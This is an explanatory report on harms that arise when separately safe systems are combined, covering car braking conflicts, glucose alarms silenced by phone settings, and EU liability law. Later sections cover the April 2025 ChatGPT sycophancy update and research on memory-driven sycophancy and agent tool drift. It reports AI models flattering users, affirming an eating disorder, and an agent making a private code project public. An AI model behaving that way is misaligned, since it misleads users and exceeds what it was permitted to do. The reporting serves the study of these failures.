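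In the braking conflict, suppose engineers let the emergency system's margin shrink from 10 metres to as little as 1, and the driving system's braking limit rise from 4 m/s² to as much as 5. If a metre of margin counts the same as 1 m/s² of braking, the smallest total change is to brake at 5 m/s² and stop 2 metres short. If each change counts as a share of its permitted range, it is to brake at 4.88 m/s² and stop 1 metre short. Somebody has to decide how to weigh the pedestrian's margin against the risk from the truck, because the calculation needs that weighting as an input.

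The search also takes time, 0.28 seconds on average in the drone tests. The car would travel 5.6 metres in that time, leaving 36.4 metres to brake. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², it would still be moving at 6 m/s (13 mph) when it reached the person. A faster computer or a simpler problem would shorten the delay, but a resolver that only has to pick the larger of two numbers causes almost no delay.

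The table compares the rules, leaving out the time each takes to compute. In the last column, the driving system does not predict the danger and requests no braking.

| Rule | Braking (m/s²) | Result | Result if the driving system requests no braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency system switched off | 4.00 | Hits the person at 8 m/s | Hits at 20 m/s |
| Driving system always wins | 4.00 | Hits at 8 m/s | Hits at 20 m/s |
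| Emergency system always wins | 6.25 | Stops 10 m short | Stops 10 m short |
| Average of the requests | 5.13 | Stops 3 m short | Hits at 11.7 m/s |
| Highest request | 6.25 | Stops 10 m short | Stops 10 m short |
| Both requirements relaxed | 5.00 | Stops 2 m short | Stops 2 m short, if the software's model includes the person |

For this conflict, the simplest rules that favour hard braking work best. Relaxing requirements suits conflicts in which both sides can safely give way, and researchers are still developing this approach. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) adds a step in which the software tightens a relaxed requirement again. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) notes that no single method yet both handles conflicting requirements as they arise and makes the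 trade-offs explicit and adjustable.

### When the conflict is over advice

Advice usually leaves more time than braking does, so a delay of 0.28 seconds makes no difference to someone deciding how to get to a meeting. But the rules also depend on conditions that are easier to meet in a car.

Switching off one product carries the same danger as it did in Tempe. A user who silences a watch to stop its exercise reminders may also lose its warnings about an abnormal heart rate. Before disabling a product, a user or company needs a list of everything the product does, including functions they have not needed yet.

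A fixed priority could work for urgent warnings, especially if it ranks types of advice, as Bocovich and Atlee's categories do. A heat warning from any product could outrank an exercise goal from any other. But the makers would have to label their advice honestly, and a company that wants its notifications to reach users has a reason to call them all safety warnings. In a car, the manufacturer can assign the labels itself.

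Combining advice separately for each variable works for some quantities but not others. If two apps recommend different amounts of exercise on a hot day, the lower amount is probably safer, but if they recommend different amounts of drinking water, the lower amount could be the dangerous one. Some advice also has no sensible compromise. If one app recommends a tablet and another warns against it, taking half a tablet may be no safer than taking a whole one.

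This method would also miss the case of the walker in the heat. The meeting time, the activity and the route each receive only one instruction, so a resolver has nothing to combine. To catch it, the resolvers would have to share information, as they do in the simulation by Zibaeenejad and colleagues, where the speed resolver receives the planned steering angle and slows the car for a sharp turn. Similarly, a program that decides whether to recommend walking could take the route and the temperature into account.

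Relaxation suits plans as flexible as the walker's, but as described so far, it would not activate either. The three products require the walker to arrive on time, walk and take the fastest route, and the walker met all three requirements before collapsing. The software would detect a conflict only if someone added a fourth requirement, such as a limit on heat strain that the software may not relax. It could then look for the smallest changes to the other three that keep the walker within the limit.

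The user's phone or assistant could hold that fourth requirement, but the plan would also have to be safe if the user followed only part of it. Unlike brakes, which carry out the command they receive, a person might accept a later meeting but turn down a shadier route, stop for coffee and end up hurrying up the same steep street.

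## Glucose alarms silenced by phones, and who must check the combination

Many people with diabetes rely on a phone to warn them of dangerous blood sugar. A continuous glucose monitor has a small sensor under the skin and a transmitter that sends readings to an app. When glucose goes too low or too high, the app sounds an alarm on the phone. Insulin pumps can also raise alarms through a phone. An automated insulin dosing system joins a monitor to a pump and adjusts the insulin itself, but it still has to alert the wearer to problems it cannot correct.

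Most customers of Dexcom, a large American maker of glucose monitors, use its phone apps for alarms, a company spokesman told MedTech Dive. The alternative is a receiver, a separate device that only displays readings and sounds alarms. A phone has many other functions, including staying silent while its owner sleeps.

### The warning of February 2025

On February 5, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned patients that phones had failed to deliver alarms or had played them too quietly to hear. FDA (2025) named three kinds of cause:

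- software settings, such as missing notification permissions, a "do not disturb" or focus mode, or a "deep sleep" that the phone imposes on apps its owner has not used for a while;
- new hardware, such as wireless earphones or car audio, which can change the volume of alerts or block them;
- updates to the phone's operating system that the medical app does not support.

The agency added that people may turn on a battery saver or focus mode and later forget about it.

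The FDA said in its press release that missed alerts "may have contributed to serious harm", including severe low or high blood sugar, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous condition that develops when the body lacks insulin) and death. The users who reported the problem thought they had set up their alerts. Courtney Lias, who directs the FDA office responsible for these devices, said that a hardware or software change can interrupt alerts even if the user has configured everything correctly.

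Regulators elsewhere issued similar notices. Health Canada's *Warning* covers smartwatches as well as phones, and adds that phone functions can block the alerts sent to family members and caregivers, so a parent following a child's glucose from another room could miss the same emergency as the child. In Singapore, the Health Sciences Authority's *Missing Safety Alerts For Smartphone-Compatible Diabetes Devices* (2025) mentions incidents overseas but no local reports. It also warns that the problem may affect health apps for other conditions.

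### One alarm from sensor to ear

A glucose alarm must pass through several steps, and at each one a phone function that is working as intended can stop it. The table combines the FDA's list with the iPhone settings that Dexcom recommends.

| Step | What can stop or delay the alarm | Why people use that function |
|---|---|---|
| The transmitter sends a reading to the phone | Bluetooth is off, or the app has no permission to use the phone's location | Battery life, privacy |
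| The app processes the reading in the background | Low Power Mode, a screen-time limit, or a charging setting that shuts apps down | Battery life, less time on the phone |
| The app passes an alert to the operating system | An update that the app does not support | Security and new functions |
| The operating system decides whether to make a sound | A focus mode, a mute switch, or a setting that saves notifications for a daily summary | Sleep and concentration |
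| The phone plays the sound | Earphones or car audio receive the sound or change its volume | Private listening, hands-free calls |

The charging setting protects the battery, but Dexcom warns that it can shut apps down while the phone charges, and a closed app sends no alerts. Many people charge their phones overnight, when they most need an alarm to wake them.

In an iPhone mode called Reduce Interruptions, Apple's AI judges which notifications are important enough to show. Dexcom tells people who use this mode to put its app on the list of allowed notifications. Without that exception, whether a glucose alert appears could already depend on the AI's judgement.

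Apple lets approved apps send Critical Alerts, which should sound even when a phone is in a silent mode. These alerts are meant for emergencies such as severe weather or, as Dexcom's *G6 iOS Critical Alerts and Time Sensitive Notifications* explains, urgent low glucose. They do not cover every glucose alert, and they can't help if the app has shut down or the reading never arrived.

Suppose a wearer sets an early alert at 80 mg/dL and has an urgent one at 55, and glucose falls overnight by 1 mg/dL a minute. If a focus mode silences the early alert, the urgent alert wakes the wearer 25 minutes later than the early one would have. If the charging setting has also shut down the app, neither alert sounds.

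This is the second of the five routes to joint harm, in which one system silences another. The interaction contrast measures the lost protection. Suppose that a person without a monitor sleeps through 50 of every 100 dangerous lows at night, and a person with one sleeps through 10. A focus mode makes no difference to someone without a monitor, who still sleeps through 50. If the focus mode silences the monitor completely, a person with both also sleeps through 50. The contrast is 50 − 10 − 50 + 50 = 50 − 10 = 40, which is the monitor's entire benefit.

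On these made-up figures, the wearer is no worse off than someone without a monitor. In practice the wearer could be worse off, because people who trust an alarm may stop getting up at night to test their blood.

### Missing numbers

None of the three regulators published the number of missed alarms, injuries or deaths, or estimated how often phones block an alarm. The FDA's phrase "may have contributed" also leaves open whether a working alarm would have prevented the harm, because some wearers might have slept through it.

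Alarms silenced by phones would be hard to count. A wearer who sleeps through a mild low and recovers may never find out that an alarm failed, while another may sleep through a loud alarm and wrongly blame the phone. To find out whether the phone silenced an alarm, an investigator would need the app's records, the phone's settings at that moment and the list of connected accessories.

Companies can count faults in their own software more easily. In 2025 Dexcom corrected an error that made its apps end a session without sounding the "sensor failed" alert when the transmitter broke down. Dexcom's *URGENT*, a notice to customers, links 54,684 complaints to the error up to May 31 of that year. The FDA put the correction in its most serious category, but its *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* lists no reported injuries or deaths. So even a large number of complaints is weak evidence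 of how many people were harmed.

That error was in known versions of one company's app, so complaints could be traced to it. When a focus mode silences an alarm, the wearer might complain to the sensor's maker, the phone's maker or nobody. No one has published a total of these complaints, but that is not evidence that the problem is rare.

### Fixes by device makers and phone companies

Dexcom's app for its G7 glucose monitor checks one phone setting itself, so the patient doesn't have to remember it. According to Dexcom's *Do I have to turn on my G7 Critical Alerts*, iPhone users cannot use the app unless they allow Critical Alerts, which include those for urgently low glucose and a failed sensor. If they turn the permission off later, the app blocks them until they turn it back on, so a person who turns it off for a quiet evening also loses access to the readings.

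Dexcom's updates in 2026 show how hard it is to keep such a combination working. In versions 2.9.0 to 2.11.2 of the G7 iPhone app, a minor file check could hold up the more urgent processing of glucose readings. Readings then piled up while the app ran in the background and appeared in quick succession when the user opened it. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2026) gives software design as the cause and warns that the fault could delay alerts.

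Dexcom (2026) released version 2.12.0 on March 9 to fix the fault and told customers that older versions would stop working after April 30. According to a French copy of the notice from Dexcom (2026), there had been 31 confirmed complaints worldwide by March 13, none involving a serious accident.

On September 7, Australia's National Diabetes Services Scheme (NDSS) announced an urgent correction to version 2.12 of the Dexcom G7 iOS app. In that version, only Critical Alerts override an iPhone's silent or focus mode (NDSS, *Urgent product correction Dexcom G7 iOS App*, 2026). Other alerts follow the phone's settings, so some may not sound, which could delay the discovery of high or low glucose. The remedy was to install the latest version and check the phone's notification settings.

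The announcement does not establish that version 2.12 introduced this behaviour, since earlier versions may have worked the same way. But customers who had installed the compulsory update in spring had an app that needed another correction by September. Dexcom could remove the first fault by replacing the app, because the fault was inside it. The second depends on how the phone handles alerts, so users still had to check their settings after updating.

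Apple does not appear to have announced a change in response to the FDA's warning. It introduced Critical Alerts in 2018, well before the warning. The FDA wrote that it was working with device manufacturers to test phone and app settings continuously and tell users quickly when the recommended settings change. It did not mention any such work with phone companies, although they write the updates and focus modes it warned about.

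### Magnets in phones and implanted defibrillators

Products can also interfere with each other physically. An implanted defibrillator treats dangerously fast heart rhythms, often with a shock, and a nearby magnet can suspend that treatment. NEJM Journal Watch describes this as a deliberate safety feature, which lets doctors prevent unwanted shocks during surgery or when the device misreads the heart's rhythm. Apple's iPhone 12 has a ring of magnets that lines it up with chargers and accessories. Each design makes sense alone, but the phone's magnets can suspend the implant's treatment when the phone is close to it.

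*Magnetic field–induced interactions between phones containing magnets and cardiovascular implantable electronic devices* (Lacour, Dang and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of an iPhone 12 on 164 patients at a Berlin hospital. The phone changed how the implanted device worked in 30 of them (18.3%). Nine had defibrillators, which stopped treating fast heart rhythms while the phone was in place. The other 21 had pacemakers, which switched to pacing at a fixed rate regardless of the heart's own beats.

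The phone triggered the implant's switch only when the back of the phone faced the implant, at most 4 mm from the skin. The phone then sometimes had to move 10 mm away before the implant returned to normal. When implants were tested outside the body, with no tissue separating them from the phone, the back of the phone affected 84.6% of the models. A laboratory test of the phone and implant without a patient would therefore have exaggerated how often patients are affected.

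A technical standard requires that implants not respond to magnetic fields of up to 1 millitesla. The team measured 17 millitesla at 1 mm from the back of the phone, and the field fell to 1 millitesla only at 17 mm. An implant that meets the standard can therefore still respond to the phone at distances closer than that.

Apple advises keeping the phone at least 15 cm from an implant. Lacour and colleagues think it is enough to tell patients not to put the phone directly on the skin over the implant. Patients can follow either rule without knowing which implant they have, because distance protects every model. No single precaution like this works for all glucose alarms, so the advice to their users is much longer.

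### What the regulator asked patients to do

The FDA gave most of the immediate tasks to patients and caregivers. They should:

- turn off automatic updates of the phone's operating system, and update only after checking the device maker's website for compatibility;
- confirm the alert settings after every update or new accessory, then watch the app closely to make sure that alerts arrive and are audible;
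- check the volume, vibration, notifications and other relevant settings at least once a month;
- call the device maker if alerts do not arrive, and report problems to the FDA.

This advice is reasonable because only the wearer knows the full combination of phone, earphones, car, focus schedule and software versions in use. The wearer can also test whether the alarm is loud enough to hear, which no manufacturer can do from a distance. The advice works immediately, whereas redesigning phones and apps could take years.

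JUCM's *Patients Can Miss Critical Glucose Monitor Alerts, FDA Warns*, a news item in a journal for urgent-care clinicians, objects that checking compatibility with both device makers and phone companies "could be an impossible task" for patients. Phone updates come out regularly, and each could affect several medical apps.

If each of twenty settings has one safe position, the wearer can go through a checklist of 20 items instead of testing every combination. Much of Dexcom's advice works this way. A checklist isn't enough when the right position for a setting depends on something else. For Bluetooth accessories, Dexcom can only tell users to test where the alert will sound, and they have to test again whenever they get new earphones.

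If a setting changes without the wearer noticing, a monthly check finds the change after about 15 days on average. A weekly check would cut that to between three and four days, but would require more than four times as many checks. The FDA's extra check after each update or new accessory helps with changes the wearer knows about, but not with a battery saver that someone turned on and forgot.

Some of the recommended settings also have drawbacks. A person who delays a phone update may go without a security fix. Turning off Low Power Mode prevents delayed alerts, but on a long day away from a charger it can drain the battery sooner, and a dead phone gives no alarm. Patients also have to delay phone updates until they have checked them, but install app updates before the old version stops working.

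Letting every alert override silent mode would remove one of the checks, but wearers already get many alerts. In a survey of 838 people who use diabetes devices, *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* found that 43% received alarms several times a day. About 37% found them often or always annoying, although 58% found them often or always effective. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review of research on children and adolescents, cites a survey in which about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted not responding to repeated alarms. It also cites a study in which half of those who had stopped using their monitors blamed too many alarms. Overriding silent mode for every alert could therefore lead some wearers to ignore alerts or stop using the device.

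*A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, an older design review, recommends instead that automated insulin systems issue only important alarms that need the patient to act, and do so in several ways, such as sound, vibration and speech. It also argues that safety should not depend on other devices or people. The review makes that point about alarms sent to relatives or clinicians through remote monitoring, but the reasoning also applies to a wearer who has only a phone.

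A separate receiver avoids the phone's focus modes and updates, though it can fail too. In 2025 Dexcom recalled some receivers because a manufacturing fault could disconnect the speaker. MedTech Dive reports 112 complaints and an incidence of 0.015% among the affected receivers. *Dexcom Recall of Dexcom G6 and G7 receivers*, a notice that the health insurer AultCare passed on, lists at least 56 injuries and no deaths. Using both a receiver and a phone would protect against either one failing, but it means carrying and charging another device.

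Health services have also left the checks to families. Children's Health's *CGM alarms*, a page from a Texas hospital group, asks parents whether the alarms wake them and urges them to check the same week. This is sensible advice in the short term, but it means every household must repeat tests that a manufacturer could run once for the most common phones and accessories.

### European law on products used together

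European law gives manufacturers duties that cover some combinations of products. The 2024 Product Liability Directive sets out when a company must compensate someone injured by a defective product, even if the company was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of "other products that can be expected to be used together with the product", according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

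The directive covers apps and AI assistants as well as physical goods. A chart by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, lists stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems among the products covered. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, so it may not cover some of the insulin-dosing programs that people with diabetes write and share.

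The directive entered into force on December 8, 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date, while the old rules still apply to earlier products. If a country misses the deadline, people injured there may have to wait longer for the new rules, because claims between private parties depend on national law.

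The wording about other products could help a wearer who is injured after a glucose alarm is silenced. A company that publishes a list of phone settings that can block its alerts can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen their effect. But a court also considers the product's labelling, so the company could reply that it had warned the wearer. The dispute might then depend on whether people are entitled to expect an alarm to work without having to get a long list of settings right.

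Two other laws apply before anyone is hurt. One, the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied to consumer products since December 13, 2024. When a product will foreseeably be used with others, the regulation requires companies to consider both what the other products may do to theirs and what theirs may do to the others. The effect on other products matters for phones, since a focus mode can silence an app without making the phone itself any less safe. However, the regulation covers only risks that more specific EU safety law does not.

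The Medical Device Regulation is more demanding but covers fewer combinations. If a manufacturer intends its device for use with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe, including the connection. The manufacturer must also reduce the risk of harmful interactions between its software and the computer environment it runs in. A company that sells a glucose app for iPhones clearly intends it to be used with an iPhone, so it must ensure that the two are safe together. Its duty is less clear for earphones that the wearer buys later, and the regulation does not make the phone company a medical-device manufacturer.

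Both regulations apply throughout the EU without being rewritten as national law. Together with the directive, they give regulators and courts grounds to ask a manufacturer what it did about foreseeable combinations. In the United States, the FDA was also asking device manufacturers to test phone settings, but its public warning relied mainly on patients.

The liability directive fits the silenced alarm better than the walker in the heat. Its wording concerns the effect of other products on the product in question, and a focus mode changes what a glucose app can do. The watch and the navigation app change what the assistant's booking does to the walker's body, but not how the assistant works, and it is unclear whether a court would count that as an effect on the product. The walker could still argue that people are entitled to expect more safety from an assistant, but would have to show that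 at least one of the three products was defective, even though each had stayed within its limit when tested alone.

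## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Changes that look good individually can combine badly even within a single product. OpenAI suspects that this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025.

On April 24 and 25, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In a test that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

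By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Nobody has published a count of people the update harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for conversations that went on through the spring and summer.

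### Sycophancy and reward signals

*Sycophancy* in a chatbot means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what would help them. The user may be right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

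A *reward signal* is a rating of a model's reply, used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI uses several signals at once, which can cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The model's resulting behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

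### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI often tests small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It did not publish how much weight each reward signal had.

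A new signal can weaken an old one. For example, a user might ask about a poor business plan, and the model could give a candid reply or a flattering one.

| Reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Candid reply's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Thumbs signal alone | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| 85% primary, 15% thumbs | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 50% primary, 50% thumbs | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

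Both replies score the same on the primary signal as before, but that signal now makes up a smaller share of the total. With a 15% weight on thumbs, training still favours candour, by 0.18 instead of 0.30.

If the changes to memory and data each move the balance another 0.12 towards flattery, the candid reply still leads by 0.06 with any two of the three changes, but trails by 0.06 with all three. Engineers who tested each change and each pair would have found the model candid every time. The three shifts add together without interacting, but the preferred reply changes when the candid reply's lead falls below zero. A real model would change more gradually, because it gives each kind of reply some of the time.

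If the thumbs signal has a weight of 50%, however, it tips the balance on its own. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting gives this explanation some support. Teams at OpenAI examined the update and concluded that its training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, such as a factorial trial, which would test every combination of them. It is therefore unclear whether the update failed because the changes interacted or because one of them would have caused trouble in any combination.

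Some of the problem existed before OpenAI combined the April changes, which also complicates the explanation. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

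### Do people reward agreement?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, searched three public collections of human ratings for a preference for agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two replies, the winning reply was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The difference of 8.6 percentage points is small, and it is partly justified because many users' claims were correct.

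For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the difference grew to 23.4 points. In another dataset, of ratings gathered from people in five countries to study their values, the difference for the same kind of claim was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred less agreeable replies. How much people reward flattery seems to depend on who they are and what researchers ask them to judge. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from ordinary users, like the votes in Chatbot Arena, but the study did not include OpenAI's data.

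Training can also amplify a slight bias in a reward. In another experiment, the Meta team trained a small model with ratings from an AI judge, which followed criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. An AI model had written these criteria without any mention of sycophancy, yet those for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the team trained one version to emphasise the value and another to suppress it. After 10 training steps, the versions trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often, on average, than those trained to suppress it. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points.

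The researchers chose those 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that training on a well-meant reward can make a model sycophantic, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at AI companies.

### How memory could strengthen the effect

ChatGPT's memory carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. For one user, the effect might build up like this:

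1. Over several weeks, a user tells ChatGPT that she is a gifted entrepreneur whose colleagues hold her back.
2. The memory feature stores a summary of this.
3. She asks whether to resign and start a company, and the software places the summary in front of her question.
4. A model that training has already pushed towards agreement can now agree with her view of herself, even though she did not repeat it.
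5. She likes the answer and talks more about her plans, which adds to the summary.

Memory would do less harm if the model corrected her, and a sycophantic model without memory could agree only with her latest messages.

Later research supports part of this account. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not so much as suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations.

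| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile may have caused this more than the facts in the profile did. An AI judge did the scoring and matched the majority of three human raters in 81.5% of a sample.

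Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, while another person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in the April update. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase was only 3.87 points.

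Neither study tested the version that OpenAI withdrew, but they make it plausible that memory contributed in April. They also show that a company can build a model that memory barely affects in this way.

### Why the release checks missed it

OpenAI described four main kinds of check before an update like this one.

*Offline evaluations* test a model on prepared prompts before users get it. For this update, they covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

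*Safety evaluations* could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Neither category includes excessive praise for a user's business plan.

In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. Users liked the update and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the New York Times. But OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update. If training teaches a model to win approval through flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval.

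Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to finding the problem. Some told OpenAI that this model "felt" slightly off. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.

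OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The numbers came from more people but didn't measure what worried the testers.

### Changes at OpenAI and later results

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training.

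Later models had lower sycophancy scores. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the test-results site Wizwand, lists 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before it answers. The improvement does not extend to every kind of question. GPT-5.1 still failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 41% of the replies that Jain and colleagues collected without context.

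Reducing sycophancy can make a model too negative. Anthropic reported that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. A company that measures only how often a model agrees with users could mistake a more negative model for a more honest one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the ChatGPT models released that August, has no separate section on sycophancy, but it reports results on a related problem, emotional reliance. In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with the rules on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considered the two largely comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a better result than GPT-5.6 Sol's on emotional reliance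 for users under 18.

OpenAI has also developed a check that relies less on anticipating each fault. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. OpenAI said in a post with the same title that it had begun using the method in its safety reviews.

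The method predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half between models, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It did worse on emotional reliance, predicting that replies encouraging unhealthy dependence would fall from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 10.6 with GPT-5.4, but they rose to 32.1. A replay of ordinary conversations might have exposed the April update's flattery, since it was common enough for users to notice within two days. Slower changes in how people relate to a chatbot may be harder to predict from single replies.

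### Stored preferences and an agent's tools

Memory can also affect what an AI agent does. Agents act through tools, which are programs that can, for example, issue a refund or change a database, and the agent must choose each tool's settings. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal preferences influence settings they have nothing to do with. In one example, an agent remembers that its user skims novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a quick check of the data over a comprehensive one.

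The team built 105 such scenarios, covering five traits, such as impatience and thrift, and seven fields, including healthcare and finance. Each model ran every scenario five times under each of three conditions: no memories, neutral memories about the user's life, and memories that revealed the trait. The researchers counted how many important settings were worse than in the run without memories. Across eight models, neutral memories degraded 5% to 12% of these settings, and memories that revealed a trait degraded 38% to 83%.

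These results are worst cases, because an AI model rewrote each scenario over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible. The memories also sometimes shared words with the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped in memories from other scenarios, without shared words, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. They did not estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

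An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 (10%) as possibly vulnerable. The team then tried to produce the fault in copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, a user's relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a private code project public, even though medical privacy law applied to the code.

Experiments on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, suggest why this happens. The memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit order, such as one to be quick in all tool decisions. When the researchers pushed the activity in the opposite direction, the model chose the right setting in 49 of 66 cases that had gone wrong.

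Two defences helped only partly. Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut the share of degraded settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every harmful memory in the 105 scenarios, where personal and professional matters were easy to tell apart. In a harder set, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. One relevant memory was that the user followed the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, which imply a vegetarian diet and so matter for planning meals.

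Memory and tools are both useful, but this fault occurs only when an agent has both. Without tools, a memory about novels could at most affect what the agent says. If a user's assistant passed the preferences it had stored to products from other companies, those companies would have even less information about where a preference came from and when it applies.

### One company, one rollback

The changes in the April update were parts of one model, not separate products, so they were not individually aligned systems in the strict sense. OpenAI also owned all of them, so it could examine the reward signals, the memory feature and the training data together, compare complaints with its own usage records, and replace the model for everyone within about two days of deciding to.

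Nobody can roll back the combination of an assistant, a watch and a navigation app from three firms. Each firm can withdraw its own latest update, but its records may show that the product works well and that users like it. No firm has a saved copy of the earlier combination or the authority to restore it on the user's devices.

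## Several AI advisers and one user's judgement

When someone consults several AI systems, the systems may agree with one another as well as with the user. Suppose a user asks three assistants whether to quit a job, and all three say yes. The user could easily dismiss one such answer, but three are harder to ignore. This pressure becomes undue when the number of advisers sways the user's judgement more than the evidence from their agreement warrants.

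### The same arguments from more speakers

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. Participants talked with one, three or five AI agents, which took their side on one question and opposed them on the other.

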